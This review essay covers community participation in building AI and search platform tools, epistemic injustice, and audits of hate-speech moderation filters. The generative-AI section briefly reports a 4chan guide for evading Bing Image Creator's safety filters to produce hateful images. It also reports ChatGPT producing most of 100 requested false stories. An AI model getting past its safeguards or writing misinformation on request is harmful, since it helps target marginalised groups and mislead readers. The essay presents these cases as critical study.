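# Community-built tools on AI platforms: power, negotiation and pay

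## Platform tools and community participation: the basic terms

An information access platform is a system through which people find information, such as a search engine, a recommender feed or a chatbot. A handful of companies own the largest platforms, and their staff decide what the platforms collect, how they order results and what they hide. Designers and activists have long asked whether the people affected, especially those with little power, should help make those decisions. One answer is that they should build some parts of the platforms themselves. These parts are called artefacts, and they include document collections, ranking rules, feeds, sets of labels and chatbots. Community co-construction means that members of a community make or change artefacts on a platform, rather than only advising its owner.

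Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja (2026) take that answer furthest in *Information Access of the Oppressed*. They propose Freirean design, in which designers build platforms that marginalised communities can take over and rebuild. They count search engines, recommender systems and chatbots as information access but exclude social media, because they say social networks exist mainly for people to interact. This distinction is hard to maintain, since many of the feeds and moderation services that outsiders run are on social networks, and Mitra and colleagues themselves look to Mastodon and Bluesky for lessons.

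### How a platform fits together

Before anyone can use a search engine, its operator gathers a collection of documents, usually with a crawler, a program that copies web pages. On a social network, the collection is whatever members post. The operator then builds an index, a lookup structure that records which documents contain which words and often a numerical summary of what each passage means. A chatbot has a language model in addition to an index or instead of one. The model is a very large set of numbers that engineers have adjusted until the software predicts text well. Ranking puts candidate results in order, and operators tune it largely on users' behaviour, such as clicks and even mouse movements. Many services now show a generated answer above the ranked list or in place of it. Moderation removes, hides or marks material that breaks a rule. The interface is everything the user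 sees, including the default feed and any menu of other feeds.

| Layer | Who normally controls it | What a community could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The operator, which chooses what to crawl, license or admit | Assemble its own documents or recordings, and refuse to hand them over |
| Index or model | The operator; training a large model costs more than most groups could raise | Run a separate index over chosen material, or adapt a model with downloadable weights |
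| Ranking | The operator's engineers | Write a ranking rule, or run a feed that readers can choose |
| Generated answer | The operator, through the model, its instructions and its sources | Supply the sources and the instructions |
| Moderation | The operator's policy staff, with volunteers acting inside limits | Write its own rules, label posts, run its own filters |
| Interface | The operator's designers | Build another app on the same data, where the operator allows it |

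Collections need the least permission. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language over ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition. The community then had to keep companies from getting the recordings, so it drew up its own data protocols. It argued that whoever held the data would shape the future of the language.

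Outsiders can build ranking and moderation tools for a platform only where its operator gives them access. Bluesky does this through the AT Protocol, the open technical standard it runs on. Anyone may run a feed generator, which selects and orders posts for its subscribers, or a labeler, which attaches labels that subscribers can use to hide, blur or mark posts. Building a web index is a much bigger job. The OpenWebSearch.EU project is attempting one for Europe, to reduce the dominance of Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Yandex. Mitra and colleagues see the project as a possible ally, but they object that European digital sovereignty is a different aim from control by marginalised people.

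Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a community influence a chatbot's answers by choosing the documents it draws on. The chatbot first fetches passages from this collection and then writes its answer from them. For example, a group of trans people in one city might gather two hundred screening guidelines, leaflets from clinics that members trust, and members' notes on what to expect. Software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A man asks, "I take testosterone. Do I still need cervical screening?" The software converts his question in the same way, finds the five closest passages and gives them to a language model, with an instruction to answer from them and name the source. The model's answer is that anyone of screening age who has a cervix should still go. It cites the leaflet and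 adds a member's note about which clinic takes bookings from patients registered as male. Without the collection, the same model would have relied on its training text, which probably has little about that clinic.

The group changed only one layer. It can replace an outdated leaflet in an afternoon without retraining the model, but it cannot stop the model from misreading or ignoring a passage. The chatbot would also repeat a bad leaflet as confidently as a good one. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026) describes a similar chatbot for LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan. Participants valued the community-curated sources and saw the tool as a way to find what their peers had written, but did not want it to replace those peers.

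### Who counts as a community, and what counts as labour

Mitra and colleagues define a community as a group of people related by shared intersectional identities, meaning race, gender, class and so on in combination. Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research*, emphasize social relations among members and their collective identity. By that account, a researcher who selects individuals with a common trait has not yet found a community. The participants in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) shared identities and life experiences but did not otherwise know each other. They are a community under the first definition but not the second, and it is hard to see how such a group could choose a spokesperson or overrule one.

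Cooper and colleagues argue that defining a community is an exercise of power, so they want communities to define themselves. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) does this for queer speakers by including anyone who identifies as queer. Dataset curators must still choose where to recruit, and the paper points out that Queer in AI, a network of researchers, consists mostly of English speakers from the Global North. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators differed within their own communities in their attitudes to slurs those communities have reclaimed. Birhane and colleagues add that the word "community" can hide who holds power inside the group.

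There is more agreement on "marginalised". Cooper and colleagues use it for communities that unequal power relations exclude from mainstream social, political, economic and cultural life. They prefer it to "underserved" or "vulnerable" because it attributes the failing to society, though they concede that any label is awkward when outsiders apply it. Mitra and colleagues often write "the oppressed", a stronger term because it implies an oppressor.

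Participatory labour is the work that community members do to advise on, build, moderate, test or supply data for a system. Researchers disagree about what it includes. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) treat people who classify photographs to pass a reCAPTCHA security check, and drivers whose phones feed traffic predictions in Google Maps, as working for machine-learning systems. Birhane and colleagues separate labour from participation, and hold that people participate only if they know they are participating. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) distinguishes invisible labour, which produces value for capital, from invisible work, which is merely useful.

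Volunteer moderators are hard to classify under any of these definitions. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) studied the people who run HigherStudyAbroad, a Bangladeshi Facebook group. They keep the group safe, check that its information is reliable, coordinate with one another and cope with the personal demands of the job. Their work benefits the group's members and presumably Facebook as well.

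### From consultation to co-construction

Mitra and colleagues place the ways of involving people on a spectrum, according to how much power people have to change the technology without anyone's approval.

In consultation, the owner asks for opinions but makes the decisions. The image study used one-time workshops to learn participants' preferences about AI-generated pictures of cultural objects. The paper calls this consultation and acknowledges that participants had no power to shape or own the results. It also points out that a single workshop requires less work from people who may have little time, an advantage that advocates of deeper participation tend to overlook.

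Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s and 1970s, when trade unions and designers wanted workers to help design the computer systems entering their workplaces. Designers and users agree on a design together, after which it is typically fixed. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), educators in Hawai'i helped design tools for auditing AI systems for harm. The workshop participants were not equally able to recognise harms, because Native Hawaiian and long-resident educators had cultural knowledge that colleagues newly arrived from the mainland lacked.

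Metadesign keeps the design open for as long as people use the system. Its main technique is underdesign, in which the makers leave parts unfinished for users to complete. Facebook's tools for group moderators loosely fit this description, since Facebook provides filters, trigger words and approval queues in which the HigherStudyAbroad moderators encode their own rules. But Facebook still decides what a group may configure. Mitra and colleagues find the same dependence on the makers in metadesign's theory. They quote a 2003 remark by Fischer, one of its founders, that normal users do not in general build tools as well as a professional designer would. They reply that communities often have the expertise but lack the resources and access. Whether they are right is partly a question of fact, which field studies can help to answer.

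In co-construction, the community builds the tools. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform of that name for documenting the Hula language of Papua New Guinea. The platform grew out of a WhatsApp community of Hula people, and a member with a technical background led the work. The builders added voice recording for elders who are less comfortable writing Hula. Members of the WhatsApp language group write translations, and its administrators review them. Urban members with more disposable income pay into a prize pool for village translators. These roles followed the community's existing structure, but the project also needed someone with technical skill, and not every community has such a person.

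In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a scale similar to this spectrum (consult, include, collaborate, own) and state that ownership, at the far end, need not be the right aim for every project.

### Participation-washing, and how common shallow participation is

Participation-washing means presenting weak or exploitative involvement as meaningful participation. Sloane and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers about it, citing development agencies that manufacture the consent of local people, companies that invite users to "co-create" product ideas, and planning procedures that make unjust schemes look legitimate. They sorted participation into work, consultation and justice, where justice means a long-term partnership for mutual benefit. Their typical example of participation-washing is a company that claims to offer justice while running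 a one-off consultation or relying on users' unpaid clicks. They asked for consent, a way to opt out and an offer of compensation wherever participation is work. They doubted that commercial machine learning could deliver justice at all.

Birhane and colleagues define participation-washing to include projects that mislabel other activities as participation, projects that carry out participation poorly, and projects that use participants' voices for aims already fixed. Including poor execution is important because it means that well-meaning but incompetent projects also count. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for methods that benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent to undemocratic decisions. Sincere participation also carries risks. Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds machine translation for African languages,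 sought its participants' input at every stage, but Birhane and colleagues point out that companies could still use its data and tools for their own products.

Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) conducted the most recent survey of the problem, *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, a scoping review that maps the literature without pooling its results. They searched for computing papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that mentioned participatory AI and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract, then narrowed 202 papers to 26. They say that most of these papers treat participation as "informing", where the two sides share what they know so that the design can draw on it, but they list only 10 papers under that heading, which is the largest group but not a majority. Five papers attempt or advocate partnerships with shared power. Eighteen deal with the stage at which a project defines its problem,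 and participants rarely come from community-led organisations.

Those figures do not show how common shallow participation is overall. Several of the 26 papers are essays or frameworks without participants, including a later version of Sloane and colleagues' paper, and Lupetti and colleagues acknowledge that much work by community groups never reaches academic venues. Even so, the search favoured papers concerned with justice, and five out of 26 is a low count for such a sample.

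Two other counts give contrasting results. Of the 80 research projects that Delgado and colleagues examined, 68 gathered people's preferences or values, and 57 of those engaged people only once. Three projects involved community members throughout. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) compiles an atlas of 131 projects and classes 39 as community-led and only six as public consultation. But the atlas includes a project only if public documents show that participants could influence decisions, which excludes most of the shallow cases that Delgado and colleagues counted, and Mushkani says it is not a census. One-off consultation therefore seems to have been the norm in published research up to 2023, and the 2026 review gives little sign that this has changed. Community-led projects exist, but nobody has measured how many there are.

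Both counts show that communities seldom influence the model. Only eight of the 80 projects let participants influence the type of model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds. The atlas records participation in formulating the problem for 85 projects, in training a model for 16 and in developing one for nine. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (Suresh and colleagues, 2024) describes a "participatory ceiling", an explanation that Lupetti and colleagues repeat. A general-purpose model is supposed to serve nearly every use, which limits how far any one community can shape it. This is a good reason to expect community tools to cluster around the model, in collections, feeds and moderation.

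### Five questions for the evidence

Mitra and colleagues set conditions for co-construction: resources should not determine who takes part, communities should be able to negotiate, and nobody should extract free labour from people who are already marginalised. Whether real projects meet these conditions depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who can build? An operator may welcome outside tools that only programmers are able to make.
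2. Whose knowledge counts, both on the platform and inside the community? Philosophers call a wrong done to people as knowers epistemic injustice.
3. How do rivals settle conflicts when two communities, or two factions of one, want opposite things from a shared tool?
4. Who has the money, time and servers to keep a tool running once the first enthusiasm or the first grant has gone?
5. Who is paid, by whom, and for which parts of the work?

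## Theory and audits: how platforms discount marginalised knowledge

The term epistemic injustice comes from a 2007 book by the philosopher Miranda Fricker. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, restated the two forms she had described there. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice about the sort of person they are. Her example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Tom Ripley has rings that Dickie Greenleaf had told his fiancée, Marge Sherwood, he would never take off, so she suspects Ripley of killing him. She is right, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

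Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people struggle to understand or explain their own experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* entry gives the example of post-partum depression before medicine recognised it. Husbands, doctors and friends were suspicious of women who had it because they could judge them only by the ideas of the time. A sympathetic listener could help a little, but Fricker thinks the cause is structural: some groups have too little power to shape the ideas that everyone shares. Sometimes the group has the concept and outsiders do not. *On Epistemic Appropriation* (Davis, 2018) points out that many concepts develop inside communities first and reach other people late or never. This second case probably matters most for platforms, whose engineers may not know about a distinction that some users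 make every day.

Fricker keeps both terms narrow. For her, testimonial injustice is always an honest misjudgement. Ripley knows that Marge's reasons are good, so he does her a different wrong when he turns Dickie's father against her. Fricker also treats unfair shares of goods such as education or expert advice as a separate, distributive injustice. But she accepts that testimonial injustice can happen without a prejudiced listener. In a case she borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, officials keep calling the same white male expert witnesses because nobody has updated the list, and experts missing from it never get a hearing. A web crawler that never picks up a community's writing could have a similar effect.

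### Four types in generative AI

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies Fricker's theory to chatbots and image generators, and divides each of her forms of epistemic injustice in two.

Amplified testimonial injustice occurs when a model repeats prejudices from its training data. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false stories, and it complied for 80. One false story was that the parents grieving after the Parkland school shooting were hired actors. Two months later GPT-4 complied with all 100. Manipulative testimonial injustice occurs when people use a model to discredit a group on purpose. Users of the forum 4chan shared a guide to evading the safety filters on Microsoft's Bing Image Creator so they could make white supremacist memes. Researchers at the investigative outlet Bellingcat tried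 it and got antisemitic and Islamophobic pictures.

Hermeneutical ignorance occurs when a model lacks the cultural understanding to portray people properly. A blogger noticed that the image generator Midjourney, asked for a time traveller's selfies, gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same broad American grin. It also showed Aztec warriors smiling beside Spanish conquistadors. Access injustice occurs when people get worse information because of who they are. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 in different languages how many people had died in certain airstrikes. Its average figure for a strike on alleged Kurdish militants was lower in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the northern Kurdish language, and its average for Israeli strikes was lower in Hebrew than in Arabic.

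Two of these types go beyond what Fricker would allow. The 4chan memes are deliberate, like Ripley's manipulation, and the airstrike answers look like an unfair distribution of information. That is mostly a dispute about labels, and the thin evidence is a bigger problem. Kay and colleagues concede that the NewsGuard test only simulated misinformation, since the testers asked for the falsehoods. The only evidence for the grin is one blogger's observation. The airstrike figures show that the language of the question changed the answer, but not which answer was nearer the truth. All four cases date from 2023 and involve systems that their makers have since replaced. On Kay and colleagues' account, an algorithm commits testimonial injustice only when people believe it over the person it discredits, and none of the cases includes a measure of what anyone believed.

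### The Twitch audit

Moderation is easier to test, because an auditor can send a platform thousands of comments and count what it blocks. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* on Twitch, a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Twitch offers streamers a machine-learning tool called AutoMod, which holds suspect comments until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them. Streamers can separately set the strictness of its filters for disability, misogyny, race and religion, and sexuality and gender.

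The team opened streams that nobody else could see and ran three bots. One posted comments, another sat in the chat like an ordinary viewer and recorded whatever appeared, and the third collected AutoMod's notices of what it had held and why. Some comments appeared in neither the chat nor the notices. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the team inferred that Twitch applies a word list before AutoMod runs. With the filters at their strictest, the team sent more than 107,000 comments that earlier researchers had labelled hateful or harmless. The comments came from four collections: two of real posts, one written by a language model, and one written by people to fool hate detectors.

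Twitch blocked only 22% of the hateful comments. It missed 93% and 94% of those in two collections of implicit hate, which insults people through stereotypes or insinuation, mostly without abusive words. The strictness setting made little difference. On one of these two collections, moving from the loosest active level to the strictest raised the share blocked from 5.3% to 6.4%.

Two smaller tests suggest why. The researchers took 110 hateful comments without slurs that Twitch had let through and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for it. Twitch then blocked all 110. To test whether AutoMod also blocks acceptable speech, the researchers picked 20 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o write sentences using them in educational or empowering ways. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such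 words when the empowering intent is clear.

Both errors occur because the filter treats certain words as the mark of hate. It will pass a racist joke that avoids those words and block a lesbian who uses one about herself. Adding words to the list makes the second error worse and does little about the first, because the joke contains no word to add. A list also protects some groups better than others. Twitch caught hate against Black people more often than hate against most other groups, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that this is because variants of the n-word dominate its word list.

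The 89.5% figure is easy to over-interpret because it comes from roughly 200 machine-written sentences built around words that the researchers chose for being sensitive. At least one of those sentences was a warning about ISIS, not an example of a community reclaiming its own language. Across the four main collections, Twitch let through 84% of the harmless comments. The test also used only English and judged each comment alone, whereas comments in real chat are part of a conversation. Still, the slur swap is a clean experiment, and its result leaves little doubt about what the filter responds to.

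### Five commercial services

AutoMod might just have been a crude tool. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five moderation services that other websites can use, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a Google sister company whose service is called Perspective. A website sends a comment to the service, which returns a score for how likely the comment is to be hateful. The website chooses the cut-off above which it acts. Between March and August 2024 the team sent about five million queries drawn from four collections, two of which also appear in the Twitch audit, so the two studies are not fully independent.

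The table shows error rates on two of the collections. ToxiGen consists of machine-written sentences that mostly avoid slurs, and HateXplain consists of short posts with explicit abuse.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
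| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

Every service missed more hate where slurs were rare and flagged more harmless posts where they were common, a milder form of the AutoMod pattern. The 33% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is doubtful, because Hartmann and colleagues also report 70% accuracy on that dataset. Half of its sentences are hateful, so 70% accuracy would mean OpenAI missed about 54% of them.

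They then tested whether naming a group was enough to raise the score. In tens of thousands of sentences, they replaced a word for a majority group with the matching minority word and left the rest unchanged. Putting in "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people mostly lowered it, probably because the services' training data contained few examples of hate against them. As a result, the services missed hate against Latino and Asian people more often. Google's service was the worst at telling hate from mere mention. In one set of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

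Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 supposedly harmless sentences that the services had flagged, and sorted them by the kind of mistake. Plain descriptions and neutral mentions of a group made up 22% to 53% of the flagged sentences, depending on the service. Dialect, reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech together made up 10% to 23%. A community's own knowledge would help most with these, and perhaps also with some of the sentences containing slurs that the researchers did not class as reclaimed. The shares would differ in live traffic, but an outsider could have spotted many of the mistakes.

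Calling these errors epistemic injustice takes some interpretation. Holding back a harmless sentence because it names a group resembles Anderson's stale list of witnesses, since the speaker is never heard. Missing a hateful comment is a failure to protect the people it targets. It discounts their knowledge only if they have explained what the insult means and the company has ignored them, which neither audit examined. Both audits also took their definitions of hate from dataset annotators, without asking the people targeted.

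### The burden of correcting platforms

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies recalibrate their models in continuous collaboration with marginalised communities and NGOs. This means more work for those communities, and some philosophers and design researchers argue that asking for it is wrong in itself.

Berenstain (2016), in *Epistemic Exploitation*, describes how privileged people compel marginalised people to explain their oppression. The work is unpaid, often unacknowledged and emotionally draining, and it takes time that people could have spent on their own projects. People who refuse may also be penalised. In her example, a white stranger touches the hair of Amina, a Black woman, who tells her not to. Amina's white companion then asks why she was so rude. Amina is too tired to explain the history, but if she declines, she risks being seen as the stereotypical angry Black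 woman. Berenstain objects to the compulsion, and allows that people may freely choose to teach others about their oppression. Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, argues that the wrong lies in losing the right to leave such an exchange without penalty.

In *Getting Ourselves Together*, Pierre, Crooks and colleagues (2021) recognise something similar in their own research, and call the load that participatory projects place on communities "epistemic burden". In 2014, after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, four of them began studying the poor official records of killings by police in Los Angeles County. They invited the public to help interpret the data, and more than 50 people came. Local groups had been going door to door to collect their own accounts of police violence. Two of these groups had no interest in better police data because they wanted to abolish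 the institutions that produced it. Pierre and colleagues concluded that they had drawn attention away from the groups' work and towards a problem that academics found interesting.

Some years later an organiser at one of the participating groups told student researchers that academics and journalists had been using its database of killings without credit. Academics had also won grants for such work, which she said "completely wiped away" what victims' families had done for years. This evidence, self-criticism and a single interview, shows that well-meant projects can burden people but not how often they do. Pierre and colleagues also stretch Fricker's term "hermeneutical injustice" to cover privileged people expecting others to educate them, which is much closer to what Berenstain calls exploitation than to a missing concept. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) similarly complains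 that minority participants in design research must also teach privileged researchers about marginalisation, and calls on researchers to respect the knowledge participants create.

Staying out of a project does not always help. In *Epistemic extortion, between epistemic obligation and political duty*, Radi (2022) considers institutions that will go ahead whether or not the community takes part. Argentina's 2022 census asked about gender identity but asked only women about live births, so it could not count trans men who had given birth. Trans people who refuse to advise on such a project may have to live with a bad result. Those who do advise usually have no contract, while officials get the salary and the credit. Platforms put people in the same position, because a moderation filter will run with or without their advice.

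### From errors to community-built tools

The audits show that company tools make mistakes at marginalised people's expense. They don't settle whether communities should build the tools instead, since companies could fix many of the mistakes themselves. Shukla and colleagues gave seven language models Twitch's written guidelines and 10,000 of the comments, with no extra training. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful comments, while AutoMod caught 24%. The smallest model would run on a laptop. Twitch already had a reasonable rule but was enforcing it with a poor tool. However, the team did not test these models on the reclaimed and educational sentences, so the comparison doesn't show whether better tools would stop silencing people.

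Changing the cut-off would also help. Given one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen sentence, Perspective scored the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, yet at the cut-off used in the audit it missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences. Companies could also provide most of the remedies that Kay and colleagues propose, such as watermarks, automated fact-checking and fairer distribution of good models.

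So the argument for community-built tools needs further premises, including that companies will not make the repairs themselves. Hartmann and colleagues were surprised to find services still making errors on identity words after years of published research on the problem. But neutral mentions of a group made up only 6% of Perspective's sampled false alarms, against 15% to 27% for the other four services, which suggests that a company can reduce this error when it tries.

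A stronger premise is that some judgements need knowledge that a company cannot easily get, or should not hold. Whether a slur is an insult often depends on who is speaking to whom. Hartmann and colleagues suggest giving models information about the sender and the receiver, but for reclaimed slurs that could mean recording users' race or sexuality. A group moderating its own space may already know its members. This is a good argument for community control of these decisions, but it is less relevant to the large share of errors that involve neutral sentences. It is also weaker where members disagree about a word, because a single community rule will be wrong for some of them.

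Community tools would also have to make fewer mistakes, and neither audit tested one. Building them would have to be more than a heavier version of the burden that Berenstain and Pierre describe. Pay would answer part of that objection and choice would answer more of it, though people who build a filter because the platform's own is intolerable have not chosen very freely. Building can also mean accepting the platform's terms. A group that labels thousands of posts to train a filter, for example, has accepted that its knowledge should take the form of labels. Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism*, argue that data often disempowers grassroots activists even as they turn it to their own ends.

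Another argument does not depend on error rates. If the wrong lies in excluding people from shaping shared ideas, then a perfectly accurate company filter would leave it in place. Fricker says that ending hermeneutical injustice would take social equality in general, and that good listening can only reduce it. On this view, communities should have power over moderation even if their tools work somewhat worse. But they could hold that power without building software, for example through a community board with a veto over Twitch's filters.

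## Theory: the proposal that platforms be left open for communities to rebuild

A community board with a veto over a platform's filters would still depend on the owner, who would choose its members and decide what came before it. Mitra and colleagues see this as the general weakness of participatory design, because anyone who takes control of the owner also controls the participation. They call this authoritarian capture and begin with recent examples. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against federal purchases of AI models that incorporate concepts such as critical race theory. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refuses some questions about Tiananmen Square. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa that Musk had helped to spread.

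Their proposal belongs to a wider programme. In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, Mitra (2025) defined the term as work on search and similar systems that opposes every kind of human oppression and forms part of a larger collective struggle. (Information retrieval is the branch of computing behind search engines and recommender systems.) Mitra adapted its three practices from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: identify the harms of present systems, imagine workable alternatives, and explain how to get from one to the other. Mitra declined to describe any particular alternative, arguing that a much wider group than computer scientists should imagine it. The 2026 paper builds on this by examining what a platform would need for that to happen.

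### From Freire's classroom to the search engine

Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator and Marxist, first published *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* in 1968. He attacked what he called the banking concept of education, in which a teacher decides what counts as knowledge and deposits it in students, who memorise and repeat it. His alternative was problem-posing education, in which the teacher presents a problem from the students' own lives, such as high rents, and they investigate it together. Teacher and students both learn, and the investigation should lead them to act against what they find. Freire called this combination of reflection and action praxis.

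Mitra and colleagues compare people who search for information with Freire's students. People learn about the world partly by searching, so whoever builds the search engine is in a position like the teacher's. Technologists imagine, build and govern the system, while everyone else only uses it. The platform records users' clicks and learns from them, which gives publishers a reason to manipulate users with clickbait.

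The comparison fits some cases only loosely. People do not learn to accept their place in society from a bus timetable, and readers of a ranked list still have to weigh the sources themselves. The comparison fits generated answers better, because the user receives one finished text and may never look at its sources.

Freire wrote about "converts", people from the oppressors' side who sincerely want to change an unjust order but believe they must make the change themselves. He thought they lacked trust in the people, and that "trusting the people is the indispensable precondition for revolutionary change". Mitra and colleagues see the same habit in well-meaning technologists' research on fairness, transparency and safety, including their own earlier work. For example, a researcher invents a fairer ranking method and then has to hope that a company will adopt it, out of conscience or because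 of public pressure or regulation.

Mitra (2024), in *Search and Society*, had already looked for signs of adoption and found little evidence. Companies rarely disclose whether they use fairness methods, and few fairness studies use real search logs. Mitra acknowledged that companies may have adopted some of the research without announcing it. Mitra and colleagues do not want such research to stop, but they expect its benefits to be temporary unless a wider movement also takes control away from the large companies.

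They therefore ask technologists to present the risks of a technology to the people it endangers, as a problem for those people to study and act on. They also ask technologists to rebuild online systems so that the same people can access and change them. People have long adapted physical devices for their own purposes, but a search engine runs on its owner's servers, where users cannot reach the code, so someone has to open it to them deliberately.

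In January 2026 Mitra and colleagues called their proposal a problem-posing framework and contrasted it mainly with participatory design. In the revised version they call it Freirean design, add the idea of underdesign, and also compare the proposal with metadesign, the tradition that underdesign comes from. Underdesign makes the proposal easier to picture, since an engineer can leave a gap where a ranking rule or a document collection would go. But at the start technologists would decide where the gaps are, which is uncomfortably close to the arrangement that Freire criticised. Mitra and colleagues anticipate some of this. They deliberately offer questions without answers, invite communities to revise the questions, and want room for communities to refuse AI altogether, though three researchers wrote the first list of questions.

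### Six demands and one example

The January version of the list has eight problems, including democratic governance, enforcement, government blocking and long-term funding. The first, which matters most for community tools, is how to develop a platform "from the margins" by making it legitimate for communities to take it over and rebuild it. Mitra and colleagues attach six demands to this problem. Communities should be able to build artefacts, reuse those of other communities, build competing ones and negotiate with each other. The platform should also keep differences in resources from determining who takes part, and find ways to pay for the work.

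Suppose a government flooded a valley for a dam in the 1960s. The farming families who lost their homes have cassettes of their grandparents describing the eviction. Descendants of the migrant labourers who built the dam have letters, pay slips and a list of the men who died. A history chatbot currently answers questions about the dam from the construction company's anniversary book, which mentions neither the eviction nor the deaths.

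Each group first builds its own collection, and the chatbot fetches passages from whichever collection a reader selects. A question about the harm the dam caused might bring up passages about flooded graves from one collection and lung disease from the other. Groups can also save effort by reusing each other's tools. The labourers' descendants have made a tool that matches old place names to modern ones, and the families adopt it for their cassettes.

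Some of the labourers' letters call the families squatters. The families can publish a rival collection instead of accepting that one as the history of the valley. But competition only helps readers who choose between collections. A schoolchild who types in a question gets the default, which somebody has to pick.

That forces the groups to negotiate. One cassette contains an accusation that a named labourer looted empty houses. His granddaughter wants the passage kept out of anything that schools use, and the man who made the recording wants it included. They might agree to remove the name, or to have the chatbot fetch the passage only together with the granddaughter's reply. The families also disagree among themselves, because some of them never wanted the cassettes to be public. Mitra and colleagues ask the platform to make room for negotiation both between and within communities, and leave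 the procedure to the communities. They accept that negotiation has limits and that the platform's governing body must sometimes decide, so the case could go to a body much like the board with a veto.

The labourers' descendants have a union archive with a paid archivist and a volunteer programmer, while the families have a shoebox of cassettes in a dialect that transcription software handles badly. Both groups may upload whatever they like, but Neophytou and Mitra (2026) explain in *Open, to What End?* why that is not enough. They use the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which distinguishes a good from what a particular person can do with it. A staircase, for example, is available to everyone in a building, but a wheelchair user cannot climb it. Similarly, an open upload page does little for people who cannot transcribe their tapes. Neophytou and Mitra conclude that an open platform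 should consider sharing computing power, labour and governance as well as code and data. For the families, this might mean server space and a few months of a transcriber's time.

The last demand is pay. Transcribing tapes, checking passages and answering complaints is work, and Mitra and colleagues do not want a platform to get it free from people who are already marginalised. But pay can conflict with the aim of equal footing. If the platform paid each group by how often readers used its collection, the group with the archivist would probably earn more and increase its advantage.

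### Combining without asking, withdrawing later

Requests for permission could overwhelm a small group. Mitra and colleagues speculate about a scheme in which others may combine a community's work with their own without asking, and the community may withdraw its work afterwards. A teacher could merge the cassettes and the letters into one collection about the dam, which neither group would have commissioned. If the families disliked the result, they could withdraw the cassettes.

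The scheme could fail because the families would first have to find out what the teacher had done, and by then the harm may be irreversible. If a cassette gives the location of a grave above the waterline, one careless answer is enough to cause such harm. Watching for unwelcome uses also takes time, which favours the group with the archivist. The Māori speakers who recorded their language in 2018 drew up data protocols to control who could have the recordings, and that approach suits sensitive material better.

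Withdrawal also gets harder as the work spreads. Deleting a passage from a retrieval index is simple, and the chatbot will stop citing it. If somebody has used the cassettes to train a model, there is no passage to delete, and nobody can remove a copy from a stranger's laptop. Other people may also have come to rely on the work. Once the families withdraw, the teacher's collection contains only the letters that describe them as squatters. A group whose material everyone depends on could threaten to withdraw it to win unrelated arguments.

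The most awkward failure is a conflict between two of the proposal's aims. To make a withdrawal effective everywhere, the platform needs some way to reach every copy, but Mitra and colleagues want to spread the infrastructure out so that a government has no single point to put pressure on. A system that can erase the cassettes everywhere when the families ask can also erase them when a minister does. The scheme would probably work well for a tool that matches place names, where this matters little, but it looks risky for testimony.

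### A layer between the model and the application

*Participation in the age of foundation models* offers a less radical plan. Suresh and colleagues reviewed how AI companies and researchers had tried to let outsiders influence general-purpose models. Most commonly, paid workers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to favor the kind they prefer. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for its model, and its staff kept those with wide agreement and dropped contested ones, such as those on whether individual or collective good should come first. Other developers recruited experts to look for faults. In nearly every case the developer kept control of the important decisions, including whether to release the model at all.

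They call this the participatory ceiling and blame it on both corporate control and the generality of the models. Companies have little reason to share control, particularly when they are not liable for what happens downstream. People asked about a general model can also draw little on what they know best. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clarity.

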